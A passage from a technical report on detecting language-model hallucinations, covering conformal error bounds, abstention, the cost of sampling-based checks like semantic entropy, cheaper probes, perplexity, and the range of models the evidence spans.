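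The same method can limit the share of errors that pass, as Hammar and colleagues do in their system for responding to cyberattacks. But it cannot make a weak detector useful. Suppose a developer has 199 wrong answers and wants to miss at most 10% of errors. The threshold is then the 20th lowest score, and the check flags any answer at or above it. If the model repeated the same error in every sample for 40 of those answers, their semantic entropy is 0, so the threshold is also 0. No score can be lower than that, so the check meets the 10% limit only by flagging every answer.

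A third option limits the share of all questions that get a wrong answer. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) uses agreement between samples to decide when a model should abstain, and conformal methods to bound its error rate. In a simple version with 999 labelled questions and a limit of 5%, the developer picks the loosest threshold that lets through at most 49 wrong answers, since (49 + 1)/(999 + 1) is 5%. The limit counts questions the system declines to answer, so if it answers only 40% of questions, up to 12.5% of its answers can be wrong.

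All these guarantees hold on average, so a system can keep false alarms to 10% overall while flagging 3% of correct answers in English and 40% in Urdu. Setting a separate threshold for each language would fix this, but would require labelled answers in every language.

### The cost of sampling and comparison

A check with n samples generates n extra answers and then compares them. With ten samples, semantic entropy needs between 9 and 45 comparisons, depending on how many groups the answers form. Methods that build a full table of similarities always need 45.

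Li and colleagues measured how long these checks take for Llama 3.2 3B on a single graphics processor. The times below are for up to 100 questions, averaged over four datasets.

| Method | Extra answers per question | Extra tokens per question | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0 | 0 | 4.5 s |
| Model judges its own answer | 1 | 68 | 174 s |
| Similarity of wording | 5 | 224 | 435 s |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 5 | 224 | 441 s |
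| Semantic entropy | 5 | 224 | 444 s |

Generating the samples took nearly all the time. Grouping them by meaning added only seconds, because a small classifier did the comparisons. Grouping takes a larger share of the time if a large language model judges entailment, since each comparison is then another call. A service can keep the delay for users short by generating all the samples in parallel, but it still pays for every token.

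The computation needed rises quickly for long answers and agents. Checking a biography split into ten claims with the procedure from the *Nature* study takes 180 extra answers. *Last Step Matters* used eight runs per question, which took about 250 steps in total for an average BrowseComp question.

### Cheaper ways to get a similar signal

*Semantic entropy probes*, which Kossen, Han and colleagues introduced in 2024, require repeated sampling only during training. The developer draws several samples for each training question, calculates their semantic entropy and trains a simple classifier to predict it from the model's hidden states. After that, the probe needs only one answer per question. It also needs access to the hidden states, which commercial services do not normally provide.

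In OpenHalDet, the probe's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.78, higher than semantic entropy's for all four models. But OpenHalDet trained the probe on answers labelled correct or hallucinated, not on semantic entropy as in the original method, so the result mainly shows the benefit of labels. A probe trained the original way learns to treat errors that the model repeats every time as safe, because semantic entropy does too.

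Another option is to stop sampling early. A system that accepts an answer only if five samples agree can stop at the first disagreement and reach the same verdict. This takes an average of 2.3 samples for Averill's birthplace, which the model was guessing, and 4.7 for Marie Curie's, which it had learned. If 80% of questions are like the one about Curie and the rest are like the one about Averill, the average is about 4.3 samples, only 15% fewer than five.

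Stopping as soon as two samples agree saves much more sampling on easy questions, but it weakens the check. Two samples about Averill agree more than 50 times as often as all five do.

A system can also choose a different check for each question. Cherif reports that an algorithm that does this cut costs by a factor of about 1.7 with little loss of quality. Bera and colleagues report that a version of BEACON with four measurements and five calls scored 0.780, while the full version with 30 calls scored 0.789 on the same test. However, the smaller version includes both of BEACON's entropy measurements, and the paper defines one of them over 20 samples, which would not fit within five calls.

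Perplexity takes even less compute. In OpenHalDet, it beat semantic entropy for all four models with about 1% of the compute, but it requires token probabilities. For developers who have them, perplexity is worth testing before generating extra samples.

### Which models the evidence covers

The three 2026 comparisons of labels, languages and combined signals tested open Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Li and colleagues say they did not cover closed commercial models or fully interactive agents. The best evidence on leading commercial models comes from the two-answer test on SimpleQA by Kalai and colleagues and from Mehta's repeated agent runs with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Both studies used models from 2025, and neither fully compared detectors. Rabanser and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but measured how consistently the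 models succeeded, not whether disagreement revealed their errors.

Checks that use only text, including discrete semantic entropy, most forms of SelfCheckGPT and rewording, will run on any model that answers the same question more than once. Rabanser and colleagues found that some commercial models do not let users set the temperature. Users can still sample from these models, but they cannot adjust how much the samples vary or get the nearly deterministic main answer that many studies used. A threshold from a study at another temperature may therefore be wrong.

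Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, create two further problems. First, each sample uses more tokens. If each answer involves 2,000 tokens of reasoning, five samples take at least 10,000 extra tokens, about 45 times as many as in the OpenHalDet test. Second, once the reasoning has settled on Derby, the model will give "Derby" a high token probability in its answer even if the choice began as a guess. A check therefore has to resample the reasoning as well as the final answer.
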